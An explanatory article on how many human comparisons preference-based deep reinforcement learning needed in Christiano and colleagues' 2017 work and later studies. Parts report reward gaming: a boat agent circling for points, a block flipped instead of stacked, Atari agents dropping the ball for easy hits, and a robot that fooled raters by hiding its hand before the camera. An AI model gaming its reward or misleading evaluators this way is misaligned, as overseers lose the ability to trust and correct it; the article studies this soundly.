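# How many human comparisons deep reinforcement learning needed in 2017, and whether choosing the questions helped

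## Learning a task from comparisons, and why their number matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The policy is the part of the agent that picks actions. Training gradually changes the policy to maximize the total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, which lets the agent work from raw input such as screen pixels.

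All of this requires a rule for the reward, which a programmer normally writes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents without giving them such a rule. They asked people to watch pairs of short video clips of the agent and pick the better one, and a second neural network turned the answers into rewards. People answer more slowly than simulators run, so the method's usefulness depends on how few questions it needs, and perhaps also on which questions the system asks.

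### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

For some tasks a reward is easy to write. The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that moves by applying torque at three joints. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a manual page from a software library of such test tasks, gives the standard reward: one point for every time step in which the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. These three terms are enough to make the robot hop. It is much less clear how to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, because it would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings.

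A reward rule that only roughly fits the goal can produce badly wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet scored 20 percent more than human players on average. *Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), describes a block-stacking task in which the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block over instead of placing it on the blue one.

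Anyone watching either agent for a few seconds could have seen that something was wrong. Learning from comparisons makes use of the fact that, as Krakovna and colleagues put it, judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. Demonstrations can also replace the missing rule, since an agent can imitate them or infer a reward from them. But someone has to be able to perform the task, and few people can steer a many-jointed robot with a body quite unlike their own.

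### Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on two standard test beds. One is the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. The agent sees a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 combinations of joystick position and button. The reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. Games run at 60 frames a second for a human player, but the emulator can run them at up to 6,000. The 2017 experiments used seven games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

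The other test bed is a set of eight robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They include the Hopper, a four-legged "ant", a swimmer and a pole that the agent has to keep upright. The agent receives numbers instead of images. For the Hopper, it receives 11 numbers, which give the positions and velocities of the body parts, and returns three torques.

All these tasks already have a programmed score, although the method is meant to do without one. Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the agent during training and used it afterwards to grade the result. They also used it to build a simulated rater, a program that answers comparisons from the true score. To keep the score hidden, they painted over the area of the Atari screen where it appears and removed the signal that an episode has ended, because the agent could learn something about falling from an episode that stops whenever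 the robot falls over. They dropped the robots' penalty for large torques because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

### Acting, comparing and fitting

The system keeps two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes update them in parallel.

In one process, the policy plays the game or moves the robot, the reward model assigns a reward to each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of that reward. The team used existing algorithms almost unchanged, with settings that had worked on ordinary rewards. They preferred a family of methods that can handle changing rewards, since the reward model keeps changing while the policy learns from it.

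Meanwhile, another process cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person. It prioritizes pairs on which several separately trained copies of the reward model disagree. The person sees the two clips side by side and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell (the interface is pictured in Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017, *Learning through human feedback*). Each question and its answer make up one comparison. The raters needed no knowledge of the algorithm. They read a sentence or two about the task and a general instruction to choose the clip in which better things happen and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For Atari, they also played the game for five minutes beforehand.

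The remaining process fits the reward model to the answers collected so far. On the robots, this model is a small network that takes one observation and action and outputs one number. On Atari, it takes the last four frames.

The three processes run asynchronously. A run begins with a batch of comparisons between clips of an untrained, randomly acting policy. This batch is a quarter of the total on the robot tasks and 500 comparisons on Atari. Further comparisons follow at a falling rate. They are needed because the improving policy reaches situations that no earlier clip contained, where the reward model can only extrapolate.

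### From choices to rewards

A rater's answer concerns a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues bridged the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from pairwise contests. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to the steps of clip 1, and $R_2$ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

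$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose each clip has 25 steps, as on Atari, and the model gives the steps of clip 1 an average reward of 0.08 and those of clip 2 an average of 0.04. The sums are 2 and 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the person picks clip 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step would not change it. The answers therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, so the team rescaled the model's output to a standard range before passing it to the policy.

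Fitting means changing the network until its predictions match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which sums over all comparisons in the database:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the person's answer. If the person chose clip 1, then $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$, and the comparison in the example contributes $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the person chose clip 2, it contributes about 1.31, and fitting raises the rewards in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1. A single answer does not show which moment of a clip made the person prefer it. The network can learn this only from many comparisons, by finding what the preferred clips have in common, which is one reason the method needs hundreds of answers.

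A tie sets both $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ to one half. In the example, a tie would contribute about 0.81, and the contribution would be smallest, 0.69, if the model gave both clips the same sum. A tie is therefore evidence that the two clips are about equally good. A "can't tell" answer provides no evidence about the clips, and the system leaves it out of the database, although the rater has spent time on it.

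Under the plain formula, a person almost never errs when one clip is much better than the other, but real raters sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which makes the predicted probability $0.9\,P + 0.05$. In the example, this only lowers 0.73 to 0.71, but the effect is larger when one clip is much better. If the sums differ by 10 and the rater picks the worse clip, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, enough for one mistake to distort the fit. With the adjustment, the loss cannot exceed about 3. The 10% is a modeling assumption, and the team did not present it as a measured error rate.

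### Why nobody can score every step, and how to count the feedback

In principle, a person could watch the agent and supply the reward directly, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, by the estimate of Christiano and colleagues. Their Atari runs lasted 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours at 15 steps per second of play. A person watching at normal speed for 40 hours a week would need 23 weeks for one run of one game, and the emulator would have to slow down to that speed. Some earlier methods let the agent learn only while a trainer was giving feedback, which was not feasible for Atari.

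A reward model breaks this link because the person answers a limited number of questions and the model then scores all the steps that nobody watched. Three quantities describe how much feedback a run used.

The number of comparisons is the simplest measure of human effort and the one authors most often report. Human time, the hours raters spend answering, is closer to the real effort. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The share of experience seen is the part of the agent's behaviour that appears in clips. For the simulated backflip, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, against some 70 hours of experience for the agent. Label efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given number of comparisons or amount of human time.

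Published figures for the share of the agent's interactions that humans review do not quite agree. Christiano and colleagues give less than 1%, while Leike and colleagues, three members of the same team, put it at around 0.1%. In the Atari experiments, a rater who makes 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, sees at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55%. A share of 0.1% would correspond to about 1,000 comparisons in a run of that length, so "less than 1%" is the safer figure to quote for Atari.

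Changing the length of the clips can also move the three quantities in opposite directions. Christiano and colleagues found that with longer clips, the reward model learned much more per comparison but much less per frame of video. Very short clips did not save much time, because raters needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. For longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly linearly with clip length. The team aimed for the shortest length at which this held and settled on one to two seconds.

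### What earlier systems asked of people

Systems had learned from rankings before 2017, and with far fewer answers. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an agent demonstrated a trajectory, or complete attempt at the task, and an expert judged whether it beat the best attempt so far. After about 15 judgments, the agent matched a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. The tasks were to drive an underpowered car up a hill and to choose drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) needed two answers on average to balance a pole, 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright, and 10 or 24 to teach Nao, a small humanoid robot, to reach a target position, depending on how many states the task had.

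The problems were small, though. The policies in *APRIL* had 37 or 397 adjustable weights, and both systems assumed that the value of an attempt was a weighted sum of a limited set of features, such as the fraction of time spent in each kind of situation. A few answers reveal a lot about a function that simple, but a network that has to learn from pixels what counts as good play can't rely on that assumption.

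The 2017 method of comparing short clips came from earlier work. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had already replaced whole attempts with short snippets, often only ten steps long, arguing that people can judge these more easily. Both snippets in a pair started from the same state, which requires a simulator that can start from any state. A program with a known target policy gave the answers. Christiano and colleagues put the questions to real people and dropped the common starting point, so their raters often had to compare clips that began in quite different situations.

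The 2017 team reported that it collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's two systems but used less than 10 times as much human time. That would mean judging a pair of clips took less than a tenth as long as judging a whole attempt. The figure for Akrour's human time must be partly an estimate, because simulated experts answered in both of the 2012 tasks and in several of the later ones. It is still plausible that clips were faster to judge, since a single bicycle demonstration could run to 30,000 time steps, while a clip lasts two seconds.

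## Tests with simulated raters: how performance rose with the number of comparisons

Most of the evidence on how many comparisons the method needs comes from runs that used a simulated rater instead of people. The simulated rater adds up the true score of each clip and picks the clip with the higher total, or declares a tie if the totals are equal. The agent still learns about the score only through these answers.

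A simulated rater is a program that answers instantly and for free, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. Repetition matters because two runs with the same settings can end with quite different scores. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained five agents per task at each of three budgets, using 98,000 comparisons in total. People would have needed roughly 80 to 140 hours to answer them at the contractors' pace of three to five seconds each. With human answers, the team ran only one agent per task. Researchers can also make a simulated rater err at a chosen rate. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a 2018 follow-up by DeepMind and OpenAI, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues estimated that their human raters mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of pairs. Giving the simulated rater the same error rate made little difference in most games.

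A simulated rater judges by the same score that later grades the agent. A good result therefore means that the agent could recover, from a given number of answers, a goal already written as a program. People might not be able to convey the goal in as many answers, because they get tired, misread the task, sometimes can't tell which clip is better, and don't notice a difference of one point.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared simulated raters with human ones. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run with 1,000 comparisons per task, in ten rounds of 100. The answers came either from a program that used the true reward or from the majority vote of 50 people on each pair. Performance was nearly identical until the last round, after which the agents trained on simulated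 answers did better. When standing, they then earned 96 percent of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 61 percent for agents trained on human answers. The figures were 91 and 80 percent for walking, and 60 and 53 percent for running. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the robot well once its behaviour came close to the target.

Simulated answers do not always produce better agents than human answers. In the first round, when the robot was moving more or less at random, human answers produced better agents on all three tasks. The crowd called many of those pairs ties, while the program never did because the totals always differed. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a benchmark of learning from human feedback, includes Atari agents trained with 2,000 comparisons per game. On Breakout, the agents scored an average of 33.5 with crowd answers and 3.0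 with simulated ones. On Boxing and Enduro, the crowd's advantage was smaller than the variation between runs. Results from simulated raters therefore estimate what human answers would achieve, and can be too high or too low.

### Eight robot tasks

The tests on the robot tasks used 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons. The tasks were the Hopper, the ant, the swimmer, the upright pole, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah", an arm that reaches for a target, and a double pendulum.

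On all eight tasks, the agents Christiano and colleagues trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward. Training on the learned reward was less stable, and results varied more around a similar average, so a single run with 700 comparisons is riskier than the averages suggest. The team drew no general conclusion about 350 comparisons, so 700 may or may not be close to the smallest number that would have worked.

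The figure of 700 comparisons also comes from tasks with simple rewards. Each reward is at most a second-degree polynomial in quantities such as positions, velocities and distances, and Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler method could have learned them. They used a neural network because they wanted the same system to work for goals with no simple formula. The network wasn't designed specifically to fit polynomials, so it probably needed some extra comparisons. But a more intricate goal could easily take more than 700.

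The result at 1,400 comparisons is surprising because the simulated rater's answers are based only on the true reward and convey only a small part of it. One of the three NIPS reviewers of the paper by Christiano and colleagues called the result "highly unexpected", since agents with less information should do strictly worse, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

The reviewer's argument would hold if the learning algorithm made perfect use of its reward, but real algorithms do not, especially when a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Rewarding useful intermediate steps as well can speed up learning. Researchers call this reward shaping. Christiano and colleagues favoured it as the explanation, on the grounds that the learned reward is positive for all behaviour that typically comes before high reward.

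Fitting to whole clips could produce such a reward unintentionally. If a certain movement regularly comes shortly before a gain, it appears in many winning clips, and the network learns to assign it part of the reward. In a public reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's system, which trained an agent on Pong with a simulated rater, the programmer watched a graph of the predicted reward and thought it rose slightly whenever the agent hit the ball. The rater could not have rewarded the hit itself, because a point in Pong is scored only when a player misses the ball.

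Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by what seems likely to happen next, which would also give a shaped reward. That may well be true, but it can't explain the results from simulated raters, which count only the reward inside the clip.

In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add two less interesting possible explanations for the learned reward's slight advantage over the true reward. The learned reward may have changed the relative scale of the rewards in a way that suited the algorithm. Or the advantage may have come from entropy regularization, a bonus that keeps the agent's choice of actions somewhat random so that it continues to explore. The team added this bonus when agents learned from the reward model, so the two groups may have differed in more than their reward. No published experiment from the project separates these explanations.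 Since the advantage was slight, I would conclude only that 1,400 simulated comparisons were about as good as the true reward on these eight tasks.

### Which budgets the Atari runs used

Christiano and colleagues misstate the number of simulated answers in their account of the Atari runs. They write that they compared 5,500 human answers with 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones, and the sentence remains in the conference version. Those three numbers are the budgets for the robot tasks, and the wording matches the passage on robots. They don't fit the rest of the paper.

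A few lines later, the team reports that BeamRider and Pong went well "even with only 3,300" simulated comparisons, more than twice the supposed maximum. Atari runs also began with 500 comparisons of random play, so a run limited to 350 would have used them all before training started. The team describes human answers as often comparable to 40 percent fewer simulated ones, and 40 percent fewer than 5,500 is exactly 3,300. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, also list the earlier agents' scores at 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons.

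Two of the simulated budgets on Atari were therefore 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues report a score of 20 on Breakout, "or 50 with enough labels", but Ibarz and colleagues list 20 at both of those budgets, so the 50 probably came from a third, larger one. The 2017 paper does not give its size.

### Seven games

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks, and results varied widely between games. Christiano and colleagues averaged three runs for each number of comparisons and measured the results against agents that learned from the true score.

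On BeamRider, a shooting game, and Pong, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. On Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, and Q\*bert, in which a character hops across blocks to change their colour, the agents eventually came close to the results of true-score training but took longer. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents learned but never matched true-score training. The Space Invaders agents often cleared the first level, and the Breakout agents reached scores of 20 and 50.

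Enduro, a racing game, is a different case. The agent scores by passing other cars, and an agent that presses buttons at random rarely manages to pass one. The learning algorithm therefore had trouble with Enduro even when it could see the true score, and simulated comparisons inherited the trouble. (Human raters did better here, because they rewarded any progress towards passing a car.)

The smallest Atari budget was 3,300 comparisons, so the good results on BeamRider and Pong show that 3,300 was enough for those games, but not whether fewer would have worked. The 2018 experiments tested smaller budgets.

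### The same games with another learning algorithm

Ibarz and colleagues used budgets of 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 comparisons on nine games, six of them from the 2017 set, and again trained three agents per setting. Much of their work added demonstrations by a human player, but they also trained agents from comparisons alone. These agents used a different learning algorithm.

The 2017 Atari agents learned with A2C, a version of the A3C algorithm. A2C adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and learns only from fresh experience. The 2018 agents used DQN, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN stores up to a million past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Ibarz and colleagues recalculated the reward of a stored step each time the agent drew on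 it, so new answers also changed what the agent learned from old experience.

Their paper sets the scores of the two systems side by side:

| Game | A2C, 3,300 comparisons (2017) | A2C, 5,500 comparisons (2017) | DQN, 3,400 comparisons (2018) | DQN, 6,800 comparisons (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
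| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The number of comparisons needed to reach a given score on a game depended on the learning algorithm, so a figure for a game is incomplete unless it names the algorithm. On Enduro, 3,400 comparisons were more than enough for DQN to score 1,000, while A2C made no progress with 5,500. On BeamRider, A2C reached a score of 5,000 with 3,300 comparisons, but DQN failed to reach it with 6,800. On Q\*bert, DQN scored higher with the smaller number of comparisons and A2C with the larger.

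Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences to the change of algorithm. This is convincing for Enduro, because A2C could not learn that game from the true score either. In the other games, the effect of the algorithm is harder to isolate, because the 2018 system also trained one reward model instead of an ensemble, chose its clips at random and kept every answer it had collected. The 2017 system kept only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones carried enough weight. Raising its budget from 3,300 to 5,500 therefore hardly enlarged the set of answers that the reward model could learn from at any one time. The main effect was that the answers were more recent, which may partly explain why four of the six games show no gain.

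### Why more comparisons did not always help

With DQN, doubling the budget lowered the score on BeamRider and Q\*bert. Ibarz and colleagues found that, across all four budgets, BeamRider agents trained from comparisons alone peaked at a low budget and then got worse. Pong needed very little simulated feedback, Enduro improved with more of it, and Breakout and Seaquest had no clear trend. Some of this is probably chance. A Breakout score depends heavily on whether the agent discovers that it can send the ball through a gap to bounce behind the wall of blocks, and three runs are too few to average out that luck.

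In other games, extra comparisons could not help because they contained almost no information. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress at any budget. An agent exploring these games at random seldom earns points, so most pairs consist of two clips without any, and a rater that looks only at the score judges them a tie. Ties also occurred in the 2017 games but were never a large majority of the answers. Hero, another game that is hard to explore, did not benefit from a larger budget either unless the agent also had demonstrations.

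Even an informative answer doesn't show how much better one clip was. The rater gives the same answer whether the scores are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100, and the reward model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to link the two through clips with scores in between. On Seaquest, according to Ibarz and colleagues, the comparisons didn't show how much more collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. The agents never learned to surface, partly because the set-up made the penalty for losing the game smaller than what an agent could gain by staying down and shooting.

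For most games, the reward models trained on simulated answers tracked the true score reasonably well, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. They could do so without predicting every answer. On Enduro, the prediction error stayed at more than four times the theoretical minimum because points accumulate continuously and the simulated rater would prefer one clip to another over a single point. The reward model missed many of these tiny differences but picked up important events, such as crashes, and the agents played well. A low score is therefore often a sign that the agent failed to exploit a usable reward, which more comparisons may not fix.

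The gap to true-score training also remained wide in some games at the largest budget. With 6,800 comparisons and demonstrations, the 2018 agents scored 85 on Breakout and 500 on Seaquest. The same algorithm scored 310 and 12,400 when trained with demonstrations and the true score. On Pong and Private Eye, the agents trained with comparisons did better than those trained with the true score. Ibarz and colleagues caution that true-score training had an advantage, since the comparisons covered less than 1 percent of the agent's steps and the true score covers all of them.

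The timing of the answers mattered as well as their number. Under the 2018 schedule, roughly half of the 6,800 comparisons arrived in the first 10 million of 50 million steps, and the rest arrived at a falling rate. To see whether a finished reward model would make learning easier, Ibarz and colleagues froze the model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent's reward model reflected all the answers from the first step, but the agent did not do significantly better than the original agents on any game. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because it found behaviour that the frozen model overrated, so the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed. In the original runs, such behaviour appeared in the clips as soon as the agent adopted it, and the next answers corrected the model.

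## Runs with human raters: 700 comparisons for robots, 5,500 for Atari

People answered the comparisons in a separate set of runs, one for each of the eight robot tasks and seven Atari games. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per game, about 44,000 in all. Most of the raters were contractors.

Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of rating. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes. At the same pace, 5,500 take 4.6 to 7.6 hours, so the Atari raters must have worked near the fast end of the range. Later projects reported similar speeds. Ibarz and colleagues estimated 750 comparisons an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. For *Preference Transformer* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues did the rating themselves and took one to two hours to make 1,000 comparisons of a simulated ant in a large maze.

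The contractors booked time slots in a spreadsheet, and several could work on the same run. They worked at uneven rates, so their answers only roughly followed the planned schedule. The Hopper agent progressed irregularly because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. Because time was short, one of the paper's authors did the rating for the Cheetah and the Reacher (a simulated arm), so the contractors' robot results come from the other six tasks, including Hopper.

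### How much the instructions gave away

The contractors had a written guide that described each goal in some detail. For the Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and the height of the centre broke ties. This is close to the Hopper's programmed reward put into words. The guide for the Reacher also said that staying at a middling distance from the target throughout a clip was better than being near for part of it and far for part of it.

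The Atari guide sorted events into good and very bad. In Q\*bert, for instance, changing the colour of a block was good, while jumping off the side or running into an enemy was very bad. Raters were to treat a clip as average play if it began with the agent already dead, but as definitely bad if it might contain even one frame of the agent dying.

The raters were not experts, but they applied rules that experts had written. The 700 comparisons therefore measure how much feedback it takes to teach a neural network such a rule. A person who had to work out what they wanted while watching would probably answer less consistently and might need to make more comparisons.

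The guide also told raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. The formula for fitting the reward model assumes that people compare the sums of reward within the two clips, which they don't necessarily do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game, in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one point and reaching the goal earns 50. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. Without guidance on how to choose, they tended to judge how good the driver's decisions were. Someone who judges this way may prefer a car heading straight for the goal to one that picks up a coin while driving away from it, even though the second car has more points so far.

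People's answers matched the sum of points slightly more closely when the question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" rather than "Which path do you prefer?" The difference was statistically significant, with nine people in each group. The 2017 instruction to pick the clip in which better things happen resembles the question about immediate outcomes, so it probably brought the raters' answers somewhat closer to the formula's assumption.

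### What a human comparison was worth on the robots

On the robot tasks, human answers were usually only slightly less effective than simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues found them between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task. Matching 700 simulated comparisons would therefore take 700 to 1,400 human ones, or between 35 minutes and almost two hours of rating.

That conversion assumes extra human answers would have closed the gap. The team tried only one number of human comparisons per task, so it had no direct evidence of this. The later experiment by Metcalf and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it, since their human-trained robots fell behind only in the last round of feedback.

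More recent results also show a modest average loss with human answers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports an average score of 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with simulated ones on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour, with five runs for each. The gap was larger on one set from a two-legged walker, where the score was 91 with human answers and 108 with simulated ones. Kim and colleagues found that reward models of the 2017 type did worse with human answers than with simulated ones even on some easy locomotion tasks, while their own model, which can give more weight to the decisive moments of a clip, did well with both. How well human comparisons work relative to simulated ones therefore depends partly on the model that learns from them.

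### Atari: 5,500 human comparisons against 3,300 simulated ones

On most of the games, human answers worked as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human answers worked only about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, which is 40 percent fewer. At that rate, matching 5,500 simulated answers would take about 9,200 human ones, or 8 to 13 hours of rating.

The 40 percent is a loose estimate. In the scores that Ibarz and colleagues list for the 2017 agents, 3,300 and 5,500 simulated comparisons gave the same result on BeamRider, Breakout, Pong and Enduro. A human run that matched one of them on these games also matched the other, so the final scores can't show whether a human answer was worth 60 percent of a simulated one or just as much. The agents may still have differed in how fast they learned.

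Christiano and colleagues suggest that rater mistakes, disagreements between contractors on the same run, and an uneven pace of work may have contributed to the shortfall. If a contractor answers a large batch in one sitting, all the clips come from a short stretch of the agent's training, leaving few answers for what it does later. Better organisation could reduce the disagreements and even out the pace, so part of the 40 percent may have come from how the team ran the project.

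The clearest failure was Q\*bert, where the agent trained with human raters never got past the first level, while 5,500 simulated comparisons led to a score of 13,000. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing and hard to judge. Leike and colleagues list both Breakout and Q\*bert among the games where the system "failed to work at all", which is harsher on Breakout than Christiano and colleagues were.

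Later experiments suggest that short clips were not the whole problem. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had people compare Q\*bert clips of the same length, 1.7 seconds, and the agents did about as well as with simulated answers. The human answers were coarser, and the reward model trained on them did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps, but it followed the true score well over 1,000 steps. In *Uni-RLHF*, 2,000 crowd comparisons on Q\*bert gave an average score of about 11,300, against 8,200 with simulated answers and 11,000 with the true score.

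The 2018 agents started from demonstrations by an expert player, and the *Uni-RLHF* agents learned from recorded games. The 2017 agent had to discover good play by itself with only a coarse reward to guide it, which may be why the same kind of answers wasn't enough.

### When raters rewarded steps towards the goal

On two tasks, human answers worked clearly better than simulated ones, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to reward shaping in both cases. In one of them, the Ant task, raters were instructed to prefer an ant that was standing upright or, failing that, one whose centre was as high as possible, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. An ant that had fallen over could therefore be rewarded for getting up long before it could walk. The programmed reward also included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

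The researchers wrote the upright rule themselves, so the result on the Ant is mainly evidence that the instruction was well chosen. A program could have applied the same rule, but the 2017 experiments did not include a simulated rater that did, so it is hard to say what human judgment added.

On Enduro, the raters seem to have used more of their own judgment. Their instructions were to favour passing cars and not being passed, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn before its first successful pass. The agent outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score and, according to Leike and colleagues, eventually played better than humans. Human answers probably worked better than simulated ones because they helped the agent explore, since the two gave nearly the same Enduro score in *Uni-RLHF*, where the agent already had recordings of play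 to learn from.

OpenAI took such results to mean that people sometimes shape a reward better than the programmer who wrote it. In 2018 experiments, Ibarz and colleagues collected 3,400 or 6,800 human comparisons per game for agents that also had demonstrations. Human answers led to better results than simulated ones only in BeamRider, probably because of reward shaping. Results were similar in most games, and human answers did clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

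In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agents learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart offered an easy hit. The 2017 guide to Breakout also mentions hitting the ball before breaking blocks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably to encourage it. But the learned reward contained what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

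Partial credit seems to help when an agent has to get closer to the goal to keep earning it. A car that keeps gaining on the car ahead eventually passes it, and once an ant is upright, it can win further comparisons only by moving faster. But a Pong player can keep hitting the ball without ever winning a point. A rater who sees less than two seconds at a time would have trouble noticing this, since a hit looks like good play in every clip.

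More comparisons may recover some of the lost performance. In Pong, the agent trained with human raters improved significantly when the number of comparisons rose from 3,400 to 6,800.

### Mistakes and disagreements

The 2017 reward model's assumption that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time was about right for the raters Ibarz and colleagues observed. A random choice between two clips is right half the time, so the assumption implies a 5 percent error rate on even the most obvious pair. The observed rate of 5 to 10 percent is somewhat higher, but it also includes pairs that were hard to judge, for which the formula predicts more errors.

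When the simulated rater made mistakes at this rate, performance dropped badly only on Montezuma's Revenge, probably because many comparisons in that game are ties, which leaves few informative answers to outweigh a wrong one.

A human answer that contradicts the score isn't always a mistake, and disagreement can be much more common than 10 percent. *MENTOR* (2024) reports that human and simulated answers differed in 10 to 20 percent of cases, yet agents learned at comparable rates from both. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human answers contradicted the true reward in 55 and 60 percent of pairs in two sets of comparisons, both of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. Random answers would contradict it in about half of pairs, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain 60 percent. The raters may have been judging something that the reward does not measure.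 In Kim and colleagues' maze, for example, people considered which way the ant was heading, while the simulated rater did not and gave the wrong answer.

Raters can also all make the same mistake. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to, because it placed its hand between the object and the camera. Asking more people would have produced more wrong answers. The team instead added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

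Better preparation greatly reduces ordinary errors. For a driving task in *Uni-RLHF*, the organisers gave crowd workers five worked examples and discarded the answers of those who did poorly on test questions. Agreement with expert answers rose to 98 percent. Short clips of games and robots are also fairly easy to judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who compared language models' answers without AI tools agreed with carefully verified judgements only 76 to 81 percent of the time.

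### What one run per task can establish

A successful run with 700 human comparisons shows that 700 can be enough, but not how often they would be. The programmer who reproduced the 2017 system on Pong reports in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* that settings that had once worked on a much simpler task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one of three reruns. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and Foley (2019) found so much variability in common Atari agents that they consider even the usual averages over several runs unsound.

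The same human answers can lead to very different results. Kim and colleagues trained a Hopper eight times on one set of 500 human comparisons, using a reward model of the 2017 type. The average score was 11.6 (an expert scores 100), with a standard deviation of 30.3. One run at about 87 and seven at about 1 would produce these figures. In that case, someone who did only one run would probably have concluded that the method fails, but with some luck would have concluded that it works well.

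The 2017 results are more convincing together than individually. Christiano and colleagues report no failures in eight runs on eight robot tasks. If the method had only an even chance of working on each task, the probability of that result would be 1 in 256. Their general finding that human answers are somewhat less efficient than simulated ones also draws on many tasks. Efficiency on any particular task is much less certain, because they compare one human run with an average of three or five simulated runs. Even if human and simulated answers were equally good, the human run would do worse than that average about half the time. A single failure, as on Q\*bert, could come from the game, that group of raters or an unlucky training run.

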